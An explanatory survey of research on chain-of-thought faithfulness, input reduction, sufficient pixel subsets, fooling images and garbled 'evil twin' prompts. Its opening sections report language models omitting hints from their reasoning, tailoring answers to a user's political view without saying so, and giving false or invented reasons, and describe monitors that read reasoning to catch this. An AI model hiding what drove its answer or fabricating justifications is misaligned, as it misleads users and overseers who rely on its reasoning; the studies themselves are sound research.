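Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training method predicted faithfulness better than its size did. The models were least likely to mention hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%) or gave the user's opinion (53.9%).

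Such rates depend on how researchers decide what counts as a mention. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 switched answers gave results up to 12.9 points apart. The rates also include some answers that would have changed without the hint. Suppose that 100 answers switch to the hinted option, 20 of them by chance, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 60 of the other 80 and in none of the 20. The measured rate is 60%, but the rate among answers that the hint changed is 75%.

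Detecting a hint's influence also depends on which text one reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that were influenced by hints, from models that produce a separate reasoning text. The hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in the final answer in 0.5% and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the final answers would have found it in about a third of cases.

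### Cues that arrive by another route

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models with cues that an AI assistant might come across while working, rather than a conspicuous hint beside an exam question. The questions had two sides, such as how to vote on resettling Afghan refugees in a county, and the prompt contained signs of the user's view. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. Some versions summarised the view, and others left the model to infer it from raw messages.

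The measure required the reasoning to record a decision to tailor the answer to the user, which is stricter than requiring a mention of the user's view. Among answers that agreed with that view, every model recorded such a decision less often when the cue came from a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. Every model also recorded one less often when it had to infer the view.

Part of the gap may come from coincidence. Across the four conditions, 43% to 58% of answers agreed with the cue, and since each cue also had an opposite version, some would have agreed anyway. If a model uses tool results less, more of its agreement with them will be accidental, which lowers the measured rate without any concealed influence. Gema and colleagues reduced but did not eliminate this problem by leaving out cases in which the model took a firm position without a cue.

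### When the reasoning text is informative

A model can follow a simple clue without writing anything down, so it is not very surprising if its written reasoning omits the clue. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, tested clues that take work to use. One gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The questions were mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts without a clue, and the answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, so a correct answer very likely came from the clue.

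METR collected 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not decipher without written reasoning. It found only three in which the model may have neither mentioned the clue nor shown the steps for deciphering it. This standard is looser than the one in the earlier tests. For example, a model that works out the clue "7 + 8 × 2" but attributes the numbers to a dream would pass, because it shows the steps. When METR required a mention of the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues, which may have made mentions more common.

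The looser standard may be enough for monitoring a model. A second model read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and judged whether the first model had really solved the problem. It detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. Even for the simplest clues, it detected about 99%. An answer that doesn't follow from the preceding mathematics is suspicious whether or not the text mentions where the answer came from.

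Tailoring an answer to someone's politics requires no such calculation, and here the reasoning helped much less. In the study by Gema and colleagues, a monitor that read the context, the reasoning and the answer reached an AUC of only 0.71 to 0.73. Adding the reasoning to the context and answer raised the AUC by less than 0.02. The two results are compatible because written reasoning is most revealing when the model needs it to reach the answer.

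### Leaving out a cue and giving a false reason

An explanation can omit a cue and still be accurate about everything it mentions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that some apparent unfaithfulness is this kind of incompleteness. A false reason is worse because it leads the reader to look for the cause in the wrong place. Counting how often explanations mention a hint doesn't distinguish incomplete explanations from false ones.

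*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) classifies explanations more finely. The researchers inserted a rationale for leaving something out into a model's reasoning, then asked the model about the omission. In one example, the inserted text raises health concerns about Coca-Cola. An explanation that cites those concerns counts as disclosure, one that claims the brand lacks global influence counts as fabrication, and one that gives no specific reason counts as neither.

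Models sometimes give false reasons for their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a model that was given a calculation and a hint that the answer was 4. Analysis of its internal activity indicated that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that led to 4, but its written steps looked like an ordinary derivation.

Other false reasons are invented facts. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), a prompt wrongly associated The Hague with Douglas County, and Llama 4 Maverick claimed to have found a village called The Hague in Nebraska. An automatic check flagged invented facts in 15.2% of the 363 answers in which this model followed a false suggestion. Manual review lowered the estimate to about 9%.

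False reasons also occur without a planted cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found models that answered "yes" both when asked whether X was greater than Y and when asked whether Y was greater than X, with a plausible argument each time. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked models to check their own solutions for illogical steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 solutions in which people had confirmed such a step, but it also flagged 40 of the other 56, so this is only weak evidence that it had recognised the errors when it made them.

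Experimenters can test a model's stated reason by changing the input. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) takes this approach to explanations of ordinary behaviour. Suppose a model judging two answers says it preferred one because it was more accurate. If the other answer wins when their order is swapped, accuracy can't have decided the verdict, however sensible the explanation sounds.

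## Confident predictions from fragments of real inputs

Deleting parts of an input is another way to find out what a decision depends on. If a model gives the same answer with the same confidence after an experimenter removes nine tenths of a photograph, the remaining tenth is enough for that model. People who examine that tenth often find almost no evidence for the answer. This result is harder to interpret, because searching for such fragments can itself produce strange ones.

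### Removing words until the answer changes

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, introduced a procedure called input reduction. It defines a word's importance as the confidence the model loses when that word disappears:

importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

Here x is the sentence, y is the model's original answer, and f is the probability the model gives to that answer. The procedure deletes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the others, and repeats this as long as the answer stays the same. Calculating importance exactly takes one run of the model per word, so the researchers estimated it from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's confidence is to each word. They also searched more broadly for the shortest possible version by trying to delete other low-ranked words.

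One of their tasks was SQuAD, in which a model reads a paragraph and marks the words that answer a question. They shortened only the question. In one example paragraph, John Jacob Astor IV gave Tesla money to develop a lighting system, and Tesla spent it on experiments in Colorado Springs. The model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When only the word "did" remained of the question, it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

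Reductions this short were typical. The reduced questions averaged 2.3 words on both SQuAD and a set of questions about images, and the reduced SNLI hypotheses averaged 1.5. The models' confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on the image questions.

The intermediate steps can be more informative than the final fragment. For the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", "Broncos" ranked as the least important word for the model, so the procedure removed it first. The model's confidence stayed at about 0.9 down to "Where did practice Super?" People need the team's name to answer, because in the paragraph the Broncos "practiced at" Stanford and the Panthers "used" another facility. The model may have just matched the verb. Asking where the Panthers practiced would test this, because a model that ignored the team's name would still answer "Stanford".

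The fragment "did" is weaker evidence about the model's rule because the paragraph was still complete and the model had to mark some passage as the answer. It may have chosen the passage that most resembled a typical answer, making little use of "did". Testing the model with an empty question would be a useful control.

### What people made of the fragments

For each task, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples that the models had answered correctly. They gave the originals to one group of crowd workers and the reduced versions to another. SQuAD scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

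| Task | People, original | People, reduced | People, reduced after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| Questions about images | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

The models' answers to the reduced versions were all still correct, because the procedure stops before an answer changes. People did much worse on most tasks. When they had to choose between a reduced version and one shortened to the same length at random, they chose each about equally often.

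The SNLI fragments still carried some information. People who ignored the text would average 33% accuracy across the three labels, whatever label they preferred, but these workers averaged 47%. Some fragments were misleading rather than uninformative. In one example, the premise describes a man and a woman dancing in the street, and the reduced hypothesis is just "dancing". The model still answered "contradiction" with 0.71 confidence, although the premise plainly supports that word.

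A second model with a different architecture gave the same answer as the first on 81.3% of a sample of 150 SNLI fragments. Both models had probably learned the same associations between single words and labels, which hypothesis-only classifiers also exploit.

Feng and colleagues mainly blame overconfidence, since ordinary training includes no meaningless questions or missing images. They found similar reductions in versions of the SQuAD model saved after every pass through the training data, so overfitting late in training can't be the whole explanation.

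Their remedy was to continue training on both kinds of input, maximising

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | reduced x))

The first sum rewards correct answers to ordinary examples. In the second, H is entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all the answers, and λ sets the weight of this sum. After this training, accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed, but the average length of reduced SQuAD questions rose from 2.3 words to 5.0. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened inputs of the same lengths had no such effect, so the improvement came from using the particular fragments on which the model had been overconfident. SNLI hypotheses still shrank to 2.2 words, and people's scores on them barely improved.

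### The pixels that are enough

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied a similar procedure to images. They looked for sufficient input subsets. For an image x, a class c and a threshold τ, such a subset is a minimal set of pixels S for which

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

where x_S is the image with every pixel outside S replaced by the average value over the dataset. They use the term overinterpretation for a confident decision based on a part of the image in which people find no meaningful evidence.

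The search uses backward selection. Starting from the full image, it tries masking each remaining pixel in turn, then masks the one whose removal lowers the model's confidence least. It repeats this until every pixel is masked, then restores pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold. Images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, have 1,024 pixels, so a full search tests about 525,000 masked versions of each image.

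For an ImageNet photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, testing every remaining pixel before each removal would take about 4 billion evaluations of the network. Carter and colleagues instead used the gradient to rank all the remaining pixels at once and removed 100 at a time. Every subset they found still passes the confidence threshold, but it may be larger than necessary.

On CIFAR-10, the subsets that gave 99% confidence contained an average of 2.2% to 2.5% of the pixels, depending on the network. The researchers then kept only the last 5% of pixels (about 51) to survive backward selection in each image and measured the networks' accuracy. They also trained new networks on images containing only these pixels. The table compares the results with those for randomly chosen pixels.

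| Network | Full images | Selected 5%, original network | Random 5%, original network | Selected 5%, new network | Random 5%, new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

Four people classified 100 of these images, all of which the networks had originally classified correctly and confidently. Their accuracy averaged 19.2% when they saw 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30%, and 68.2% with 50%. Guessing would give 10%.

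So few pixels are enough partly because confidence saturates. If the nine other classes are tied, a lead of 6.8 in the score already gives 99% confidence, and further evidence raises it very little. A network with a much larger lead on the full image can lose most of that lead and still pass the threshold. Rescaling the scores so that confidence matched accuracy raised ResNet18's average subset from 2.5% of the pixels to 3.5%, which is still far too few for people to recognize the image.

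On ImageNet, Inception-v3 needed 9.1% of an image on average to reach 90% confidence. The pixels often lay outside the object, such as on the plate and table around a pizza or in the sky around a traffic light. Other subsets of pixels might also be sufficient, so this doesn't establish that the network doesn't use the pizza. The pixels' locations also depend on the search method. On CIFAR-10, the gradient method selected pixels near the edges of the image much more than the pixel-by-pixel method did on the same network.

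Misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets of pixels than correctly classified ones. The networks were less confident about the misclassified images, which should have made their subsets larger. This correlation suggests that small subsets matter in practice, but it doesn't show that relying on few pixels caused the errors.

### Subsets that fail on other networks

Carter and colleagues argue that the selected pixels are real statistical signals in the benchmark. If the pixels reflected only the quirks of one overconfident network, a new network trained on them shouldn't be able to classify new images.

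But the same pixels work badly on other networks that have already been trained on full images. One ResNet18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting point scored 25.8% on them, ResNet20 scored 29.2% and VGG16 scored 27.5%. These scores are much closer to the 19.2% that people achieved than to the first network's score. The two tests used different images and versions of the networks, so the comparison is rough, but most of the apparent gap between people and networks seems to depend on which network the pixels were selected for, since none were selected to suit the four people.

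Carter and colleagues infer that CIFAR-10 contains many predictive patterns and that each network learns to use some of them. A new network can then learn whichever pattern the selected pixels preserve. The results are consistent with this explanation, but the new network could also be learning something that the selection process added.

### When the choice of pixels gives the answer away

In backward selection, a trained network that is given the whole image determines which pixels are kept. If the network tends to keep pixels in different places for cats and for ships, the positions of those pixels indicate its answer, whatever their colours.

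*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines a method that trains two networks together, one to select important pixels and the other to classify the image from those pixels alone. With a single pixel per image, the method classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy. One pixel would normally reveal very little about which digit was written, but the selecting network had already identified the digit and encoded its answer in the pixel's position.

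Backward selection doesn't train the selecting network to send such a code, but the positions of the selected pixels can still reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, using masks from standard methods that rank pixels by importance. They trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, which recorded where the important pixels were but not their values. The network reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85% for full images.

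They also break down the information that a masked image carries about its class:

I(image; class) = I(image; class | mask) + I(mask; class) − I(mask; class | image)

The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixel values add once the mask is known. The second is the information in the mask alone, and the third is the information the mask would add once the masked image is known. If every missing pixel has the same fixed colour, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is zero and a new network can use all the information in the mask. Carter and colleagues filled the missing pixels with a fixed value, so their new networks could have done this.

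Some of their own results suggest that this happened. A new ResNet20 trained on the pixels that ResNet18 had selected scored 94.9%, compared with 92.5% for ResNet20 with full images. On a set of corrupted images, the same change raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 75.1%, matching ResNet18's score on the full images. Discarding 95% of an image adds no evidence about its class, so the improvement must come from the network that chose the pixels. That network may have helped by removing misleading pixels, or by revealing its answer through the positions of the pixels it kept.

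One could separate these explanations by training a new network on the positions alone, as Rong and colleagues did. Jethani and colleagues propose another control, EVAL-X, which trains the evaluating network on random masks and then tests it on the selected pixels. Random positions carry no information about the class, so the network can't learn to infer the class from the positions and has to use the pixel values. Carter and colleagues trained networks on random pixels, but tested them on random pixels and full images rather than on the selected pixels.

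To address this, Rong and colleagues fill each gap with a noisy average of the neighbouring pixels, which makes the mask harder to detect. This reduces the leakage but may not remove it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that smoothing the importance scores before making the masks still changed the results in most comparisons.

### Images unlike anything in training

The original networks never trained on masked images, so they could not have learned a code from the positions of the remaining pixels. But an image with 95% of its pixels missing is unlike anything in their training data, so their response to it may have little to do with how they classify a normal photograph.

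Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how blacking out parts of an image affects a model's predictions. When they blacked out a random half of the patches in ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 often answered "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. Its answers were already mostly unrelated to the picture when a quarter of the image was missing, and they changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant parts first. They call this missingness bias.

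The same bias probably explains why random 5% subsets reduced the original CIFAR-10 networks to chance. On another 2,000 images, with equal numbers in each class, all five copies of ResNet20 scored exactly 10%, as they would if they gave every masked image the same answer. Backward selection searches through hundreds of thousands of these unfamiliar masked images for those that still produce the original answer. It may keep some pixels because they counteract the effect of the mask, rather than because the network uses them in the full photograph. This would also help explain why the selected pixels fail on a second copy of the network, which may react to masks differently.

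Jain and colleagues found that retraining ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out greatly reduced the bias. Carter and colleagues trained networks with a random 20% of the pixels missing, and the networks then needed larger subsets of pixels to reach the same confidence. For ResNet18, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.2% on ordinary images but rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on corrupted ones. Carter and colleagues suggest that the missing pixels disrupt the misleading patterns, but the networks may simply have learned to handle gaps. That explanation doesn't apply to averaging several networks, which also increased the size of the subsets but used no masked training images.

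### What the random pixels rule out

The random-pixel control shows that the original networks don't keep their predictions on just any 5% of an image's pixels. But it doesn't show whether the chosen pixels matter because they contain evidence or because they offset the effect of the mask.

The control shows that leakage can't explain all of the new networks' accuracy, because a network that scores about 50% on randomly placed pixels must be using their values. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is still 39 to 44 percentage points higher on selected pixels than on random ones. Better evidence and leaked answers could each explain some of that gap, but the control can't show how much each contributes.

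The gap is much smaller on ImageNet. Inception-v3 scored 71.4% when trained and tested on the selected 10% of pixels and 64.5% on a random 10%, compared with 77.2% for the original network on full images. Random pixels are therefore enough for most of the accuracy. The correct class was among the network's top five answers slightly more often with random pixels (85.4%) than with selected ones (83.7%). This would be expected if the selected pixels favour the top answer of the network that selected them and preserve less evidence for the alternatives.

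These ImageNet results are strong evidence that a tenth of the pixels carries a real signal, but weaker evidence that people can't use that signal. A random tenth of a 299-by-299 image contains as many pixels as a thumbnail of about 95 by 95. An image is harder to recognise from pixels scattered over a blank background than from a thumbnail, but the scattered pixels preserve much of the same colour and layout. Carter and colleagues tested people only on CIFAR-10, and only on selected pixels, so their experiments don't establish how well people would recognise ImageNet images from a random tenth of the pixels.

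### Transformers and language models

Carter and colleagues also ran their gradient method on a vision transformer. The one subset they show looks as meaningless as those from the convolutional networks, but one example is little evidence, and they masked pixels instead of removing them. A transformer allows a cleaner test because an experimenter can leave out some image patches entirely. When Jain and colleagues did this, their transformer usually kept its answer or gave a related one, even with large parts of the image missing.

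Related studies of large language models mostly shorten the instructions and examples in a prompt rather than the input to be classified. In *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) deleted words from prompts and kept the deletions that maintained or improved accuracy on a set of test questions. InstructGPT solved 81.5% of a set of arithmetic problems when instructed to work carefully step by step, and 86.7% with the shortened instruction "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer". People can still understand that instruction, but many of the shortened worked examples became incoherent and still improved accuracy.

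Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, used a search closer to input reduction. Their prompt contained a worked example of turning requests for Python functions into logical expressions. They deleted pieces of the example as long as the model's output stayed the same on two test inputs and again on a repeat run. Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, the search removed 65.3% of the text on average, ranging from 38% for one run of Mistral-Small-24B to 87% for one run of Llama-3.3-70B. The search could delete the ordinary prose but mostly had to keep the labels, the constraints and the logical expressions.

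Keeping those things is sensible, since the task was to reproduce a format. Some of the shortened examples also worked on other models, unlike the pixels selected on CIFAR-10. But the study used only one example, of 1,749 characters, and two test inputs, so the deleted prose might still matter for other requests. Both studies measure how much of a prompt is redundant for a model, which is not enough to establish overinterpretation.

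*Short-Context Dominance* (2025) comes closer to the definition of a sufficient input subset. It looks for the shortest stretch of preceding text from which a language model still predicts the next word or word fragment correctly, by at least a set margin over the runner-up. The search cuts text only from the beginning, so an unbroken passage of ordinary writing remains. The model is therefore less likely to be responding to gaps, but the search can't find scattered words like those left by input reduction. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) doesn't use a search. It shortens text in fixed steps according to parts of speech, so the choice of remaining words doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one model.

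## Confident predictions on inputs made to be unintelligible

Input reduction and backward selection start from a real sentence or photograph and remove parts of it. A search can also start from random pixels or arbitrary words and build an input that a model classifies confidently. If people can't recognise the result, it is called a fooling input. Such inputs test a network on data very different from its training examples, and researchers disagree about how unrecognisable some of them are.

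### Evolving images towards a label

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made fooling images with a program that imitates natural selection. For each class, the program stores the image that the network has so far assigned to that class with the highest confidence. At each step, it makes a randomly altered copy of one of these images and runs the network on it. If the copy gets higher confidence for some class than that class's stored image, it replaces that image. The procedure does not reward images for being unrecognisable, and the researchers had hoped for recognisable ones.

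They tried two ways of describing an image. The direct encoding stores separate numbers for every pixel and begins with random noise. The pattern-based encoding evolves a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. One change to that network can alter the whole picture, so this encoding tends to produce symmetry, stripes and repeated shapes. Visitors to a picture-breeding website had already used it to make recognisable images, so the encoding doesn't in itself make the results meaningless.

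The targets were LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and AlexNet, trained on ImageNet.

| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (10 classes) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (10 classes) | Pattern-based | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (1,000 classes) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (1,000 classes) | Pattern-based | 5,000 | 88.11% |

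For every digit, the search with the direct encoding took no more than 50 generations to produce images that look like television static but that LeNet classified as that digit with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool this way, but the search still reached 99% confidence for 45 classes. AlexNet's median confidence in the pattern-based images was close to its confidence in natural photographs.

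Many of the pattern-based images contain features of their class. The "starfish" has orange on blue, the "baseball" has red stitching on white and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Often a motif repeats many times, and erasing some of the copies usually lowered the network's confidence a little. A network that adds up local evidence, as BagNets do by design, would respond this way, because each copy would add to the evidence for the class, however many there were.

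The images are partly specific to the network used in the search. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64% of the images, but both were at least 99% confident in only 6%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet agreed on the label for about a fifth of the images. That is far more than chance would produce with 1,000 classes, so the networks must share some of the features involved.

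### Training on fooling images

Adding a "fooling image" class and retraining did not make new fooling images harder to evolve on MNIST. Nguyen and colleagues did this 15 times, each time evolving new pattern-based images against the latest network and adding them to the training set. By the end, a quarter of the training images were fooling images.

On ImageNet, one round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the breeding website into the fooling class. It had apparently learned what pattern-based images look like, which is easier than learning to tell whether an image shows anything. Its resistance may therefore not extend to other kinds of image, such as those the researchers had made to fool the original network by following the gradient of its confidence.

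### Why confidence can be high far from the data

A classifier divides the whole space of possible images among its classes, and photographs occupy a tiny part of that space. An image can lie deep inside the region for "starfish" without being near any starfish in the training set. Softmax then has to share out 100% of the probability among the known classes. With two classes, the confidence is

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

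where the gap is the difference between the two scores. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. With more classes, the winner has to beat more rivals: 99.99% confidence takes a lead of 9.2 over one rival, but 16.1 over 999 tied rivals. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a related reason why their search did worst on cats and dogs. ImageNet has many breeds, so an image that suits one of them tends to raise the scores of similar breeds too.

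This doesn't explain why the gap should be large for an input unlike any training example. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions*, proved that for ReLU networks it eventually must be. Such a network is piecewise linear: it cuts the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. Now multiply an input by a growing factor α. The input moves outwards along a straight line, which can cross only finitely many boundaries, so from some point on it stays in one region. There the gap between any two classes is

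gap = slope × α + constant

If the slope is 0.4 and the constant is zero, the gap is 2 at α = 5 and 10 at α = 25. Between those two classes, confidence in the higher-scoring one rises from 88% to 99.995%, although only the scale of the input has changed. The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided no region has two classes with identical slopes in every direction.

Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only delays the effect. The softmax function alone doesn't cause it, since Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near stored training examples, gives almost equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

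Pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. To see whether it matters in practice, the researchers multiplied random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor needed ranged from 1.5 for MNIST to 28.1 for a network trained on house numbers. They then cut the pixel values back to the permitted range, and the networks were still over 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images. At a factor of 28, about 96% of the pixel values end up at their maximum, so the images for the house-number network were nearly blank white.

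Hein and colleagues also trained networks to assign equal probability to every class when shown noise. In a stronger version, they first altered each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, then trained the network on the altered image. The table shows the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10. The lowest confidence these networks can have is 10%.

| Images shown | Standard training | Trained on noise | Trained on altered noise |
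|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (other kinds of object) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The training solved the problem it was meant to solve and also helped with house numbers, without reducing accuracy. It did not help with photographs of objects outside the ten classes. Like the retrained ImageNet network, these networks had learned to reject a particular type of image, which does not include an ordinary photograph of an unfamiliar animal. Scaling up the noise still produced 99.9% confidence, though the median scaling factor required rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

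### Can people guess the label?

Nguyen and colleagues called their images unrecognisable without testing people on them. Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran that test in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They showed 200 people 48 of the pattern-based images, each with AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from another image, and asked which label the machine had produced. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

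People might have matched the machine's labels by colour alone, preferring "bagel" to "pinwheel" for a golden blob. So another group chose between the machine's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". For 71% of the images, more people picked the first choice than chance would predict. In a further version, participants were simply asked what the image was and picked from all 48 labels, and 90% of them agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

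That last figure is the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance, by any margin. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that the average participant agreed with the machine on about 10% of the images. Chance is 2%, so the effect is real, but no participant agreed on as many as half of the images. By the original way of counting, 45% of blindfolded participants would also have been counted as agreeing with the machine. Agreement also varied greatly between images. The image labelled "chain-link fence" looked like one, but for 21 of the 48 images agreement was at or below chance.

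Dujmović and colleagues then varied the wrong answers. For one image, a bright orange curve that AlexNet classified as a volcano, they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, all of which can include such a shape. Across ten images with alternatives of this kind, people agreed with AlexNet 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time.

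The choice of images mattered as much. For each of ten classes, the researchers took the evolved images that people found most and least typical. The network was equally confident in both, but people agreed with it well above chance on the most typical images and below chance on the least typical. Agreement was at chance for directly encoded digits and for new static images made to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18, although Zhou and Firestone had found 29% agreement on eight of the original static images, where chance was 12.5%.

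These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In many pattern-based images, people can see a cue that fits the network's label, but an orange curve leaves a person with several possibilities, while the network is more than 99% confident in one. The experiment with competing labels can't show whether the network also used other cues, because the experimenters chose those labels to fit what people could see. With the digits and the new static, people found no usable cue, which is a deeper mismatch.

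The disagreement between networks and people isn't peculiar to one network either. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 images on which ten networks largely agreed. Two networks chosen at random gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person did so only about 10% of the time when the alternative labels were competitive. People agreed with one another more than they did with the networks.

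### Unreadable prompts

Language models respond predictably to some text that looks like nonsense. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, compared prompts written by people with prompts found by an automatic search. Both were meant to retrieve facts, such as the continent a place belongs to. The model OPT-1.3b answered correctly 28.8% of the time with the human-written prompts and 46.1% of the time with the automatic ones. One successful prompt for continents was "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough". The two kinds of prompt also activated largely different internal units, so a model can reach the same answer in different ways.

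Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for garbled prompts that reproduce the effect of a particular readable one. They collected 100 responses to the original prompt, then searched for another string that made those responses as likely as possible. They measure the remaining difference as

distance = average of [log P(response | original) − log P(response | twin)]

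where the average runs over responses to the original prompt. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", at a distance of 3.7. When GPT-4 had to guess the prompt from the responses, it suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", at a distance of 19.4.

The comparison favours the twin, because the search minimised this same distance and GPT-4's question omits the request for two ways. The twin is also partly intelligible, since it contains "aerate soil" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two". The most successful searches started from GPT-4's readable guess, so some words from that guess may remain in the twin.

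Many twins work on models that were not used to find them. Melamed and colleagues took 100 twins found with Vicuna-7B and had GPT-4 grade whether other models' responses to them answered the original prompts. Gemini Pro's responses got the top grade for 75 twins, GPT-4's for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36.

### How much is recovered keywords?

Melamed and colleagues tested whether a model responds only to the few meaningful words in such a prompt and ignores the rest. They replaced one token (a word or word fragment) at a time with a marker for an unknown word. This generally changed the model's behaviour more in the garbled twins than in the readable originals, so the garbled parts do affect the model's behaviour.

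In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied 208 ten-token prompts that made the model Pythia-6.9B continue with a particular sentence. About 20% of the tokens could be removed without changing the continuation. The researchers then tried replacing each remaining token with 10,000 common ones, and 76% had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Some were keywords that could be replaced only by related words, such as "Tehran" by "Iran". Others were fillers that could be replaced by hundreds of unrelated tokens. The last token could almost never be changed, and it usually led naturally into the continuation.

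This helps to explain the earlier result. A filler has to be there, and many tokens can serve as one, but a single fixed marker may not be among them. The four researchers could also tell fairly well which tokens mattered. Those they marked as important had a median of 2 working substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest. But they made these judgements after seeing the continuation, which is easier than interpreting the prompts without it.

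Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, provide a baseline for the keyword explanation. Their search shuffles a sentence's words, inserts exclamation marks, and then repeatedly changes tokens so that two models can more easily reconstruct the original. They gave the resulting text to five other models and asked ordinary questions about it. One set of texts stated facts about invented people and companies, and the other came from simple arithmetic problems.

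| Text | Invented facts | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Shuffled, with exclamation marks | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| After the search | 0.80 | 0.54 |

Keywords account for much of the result but not all of it. On the invented facts, accuracy on shuffled text was more than half of that on natural text. The search recovered 0.26 of the 0.44 lost by shuffling, or 59%. On arithmetic, where it matters which number goes with which object, it recovered 44% of the loss.

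The first set of questions is also fairly easy to answer by keyword matching. If a text says that a company launched an initiative, a model can answer "Which company?" by copying the only name in the text. When Duan and colleagues excluded the original words from the search, the results were significantly worse.

Another control kept the most influential 70% of the tokens in their original order. Llama-3-70B then solved 24% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 75% with the searched text. In the paper's example, however, the deletion removes one of the numbers needed for the answer, while the searched text keeps them all, so the gap is weaker evidence against a keyword explanation than it appears.

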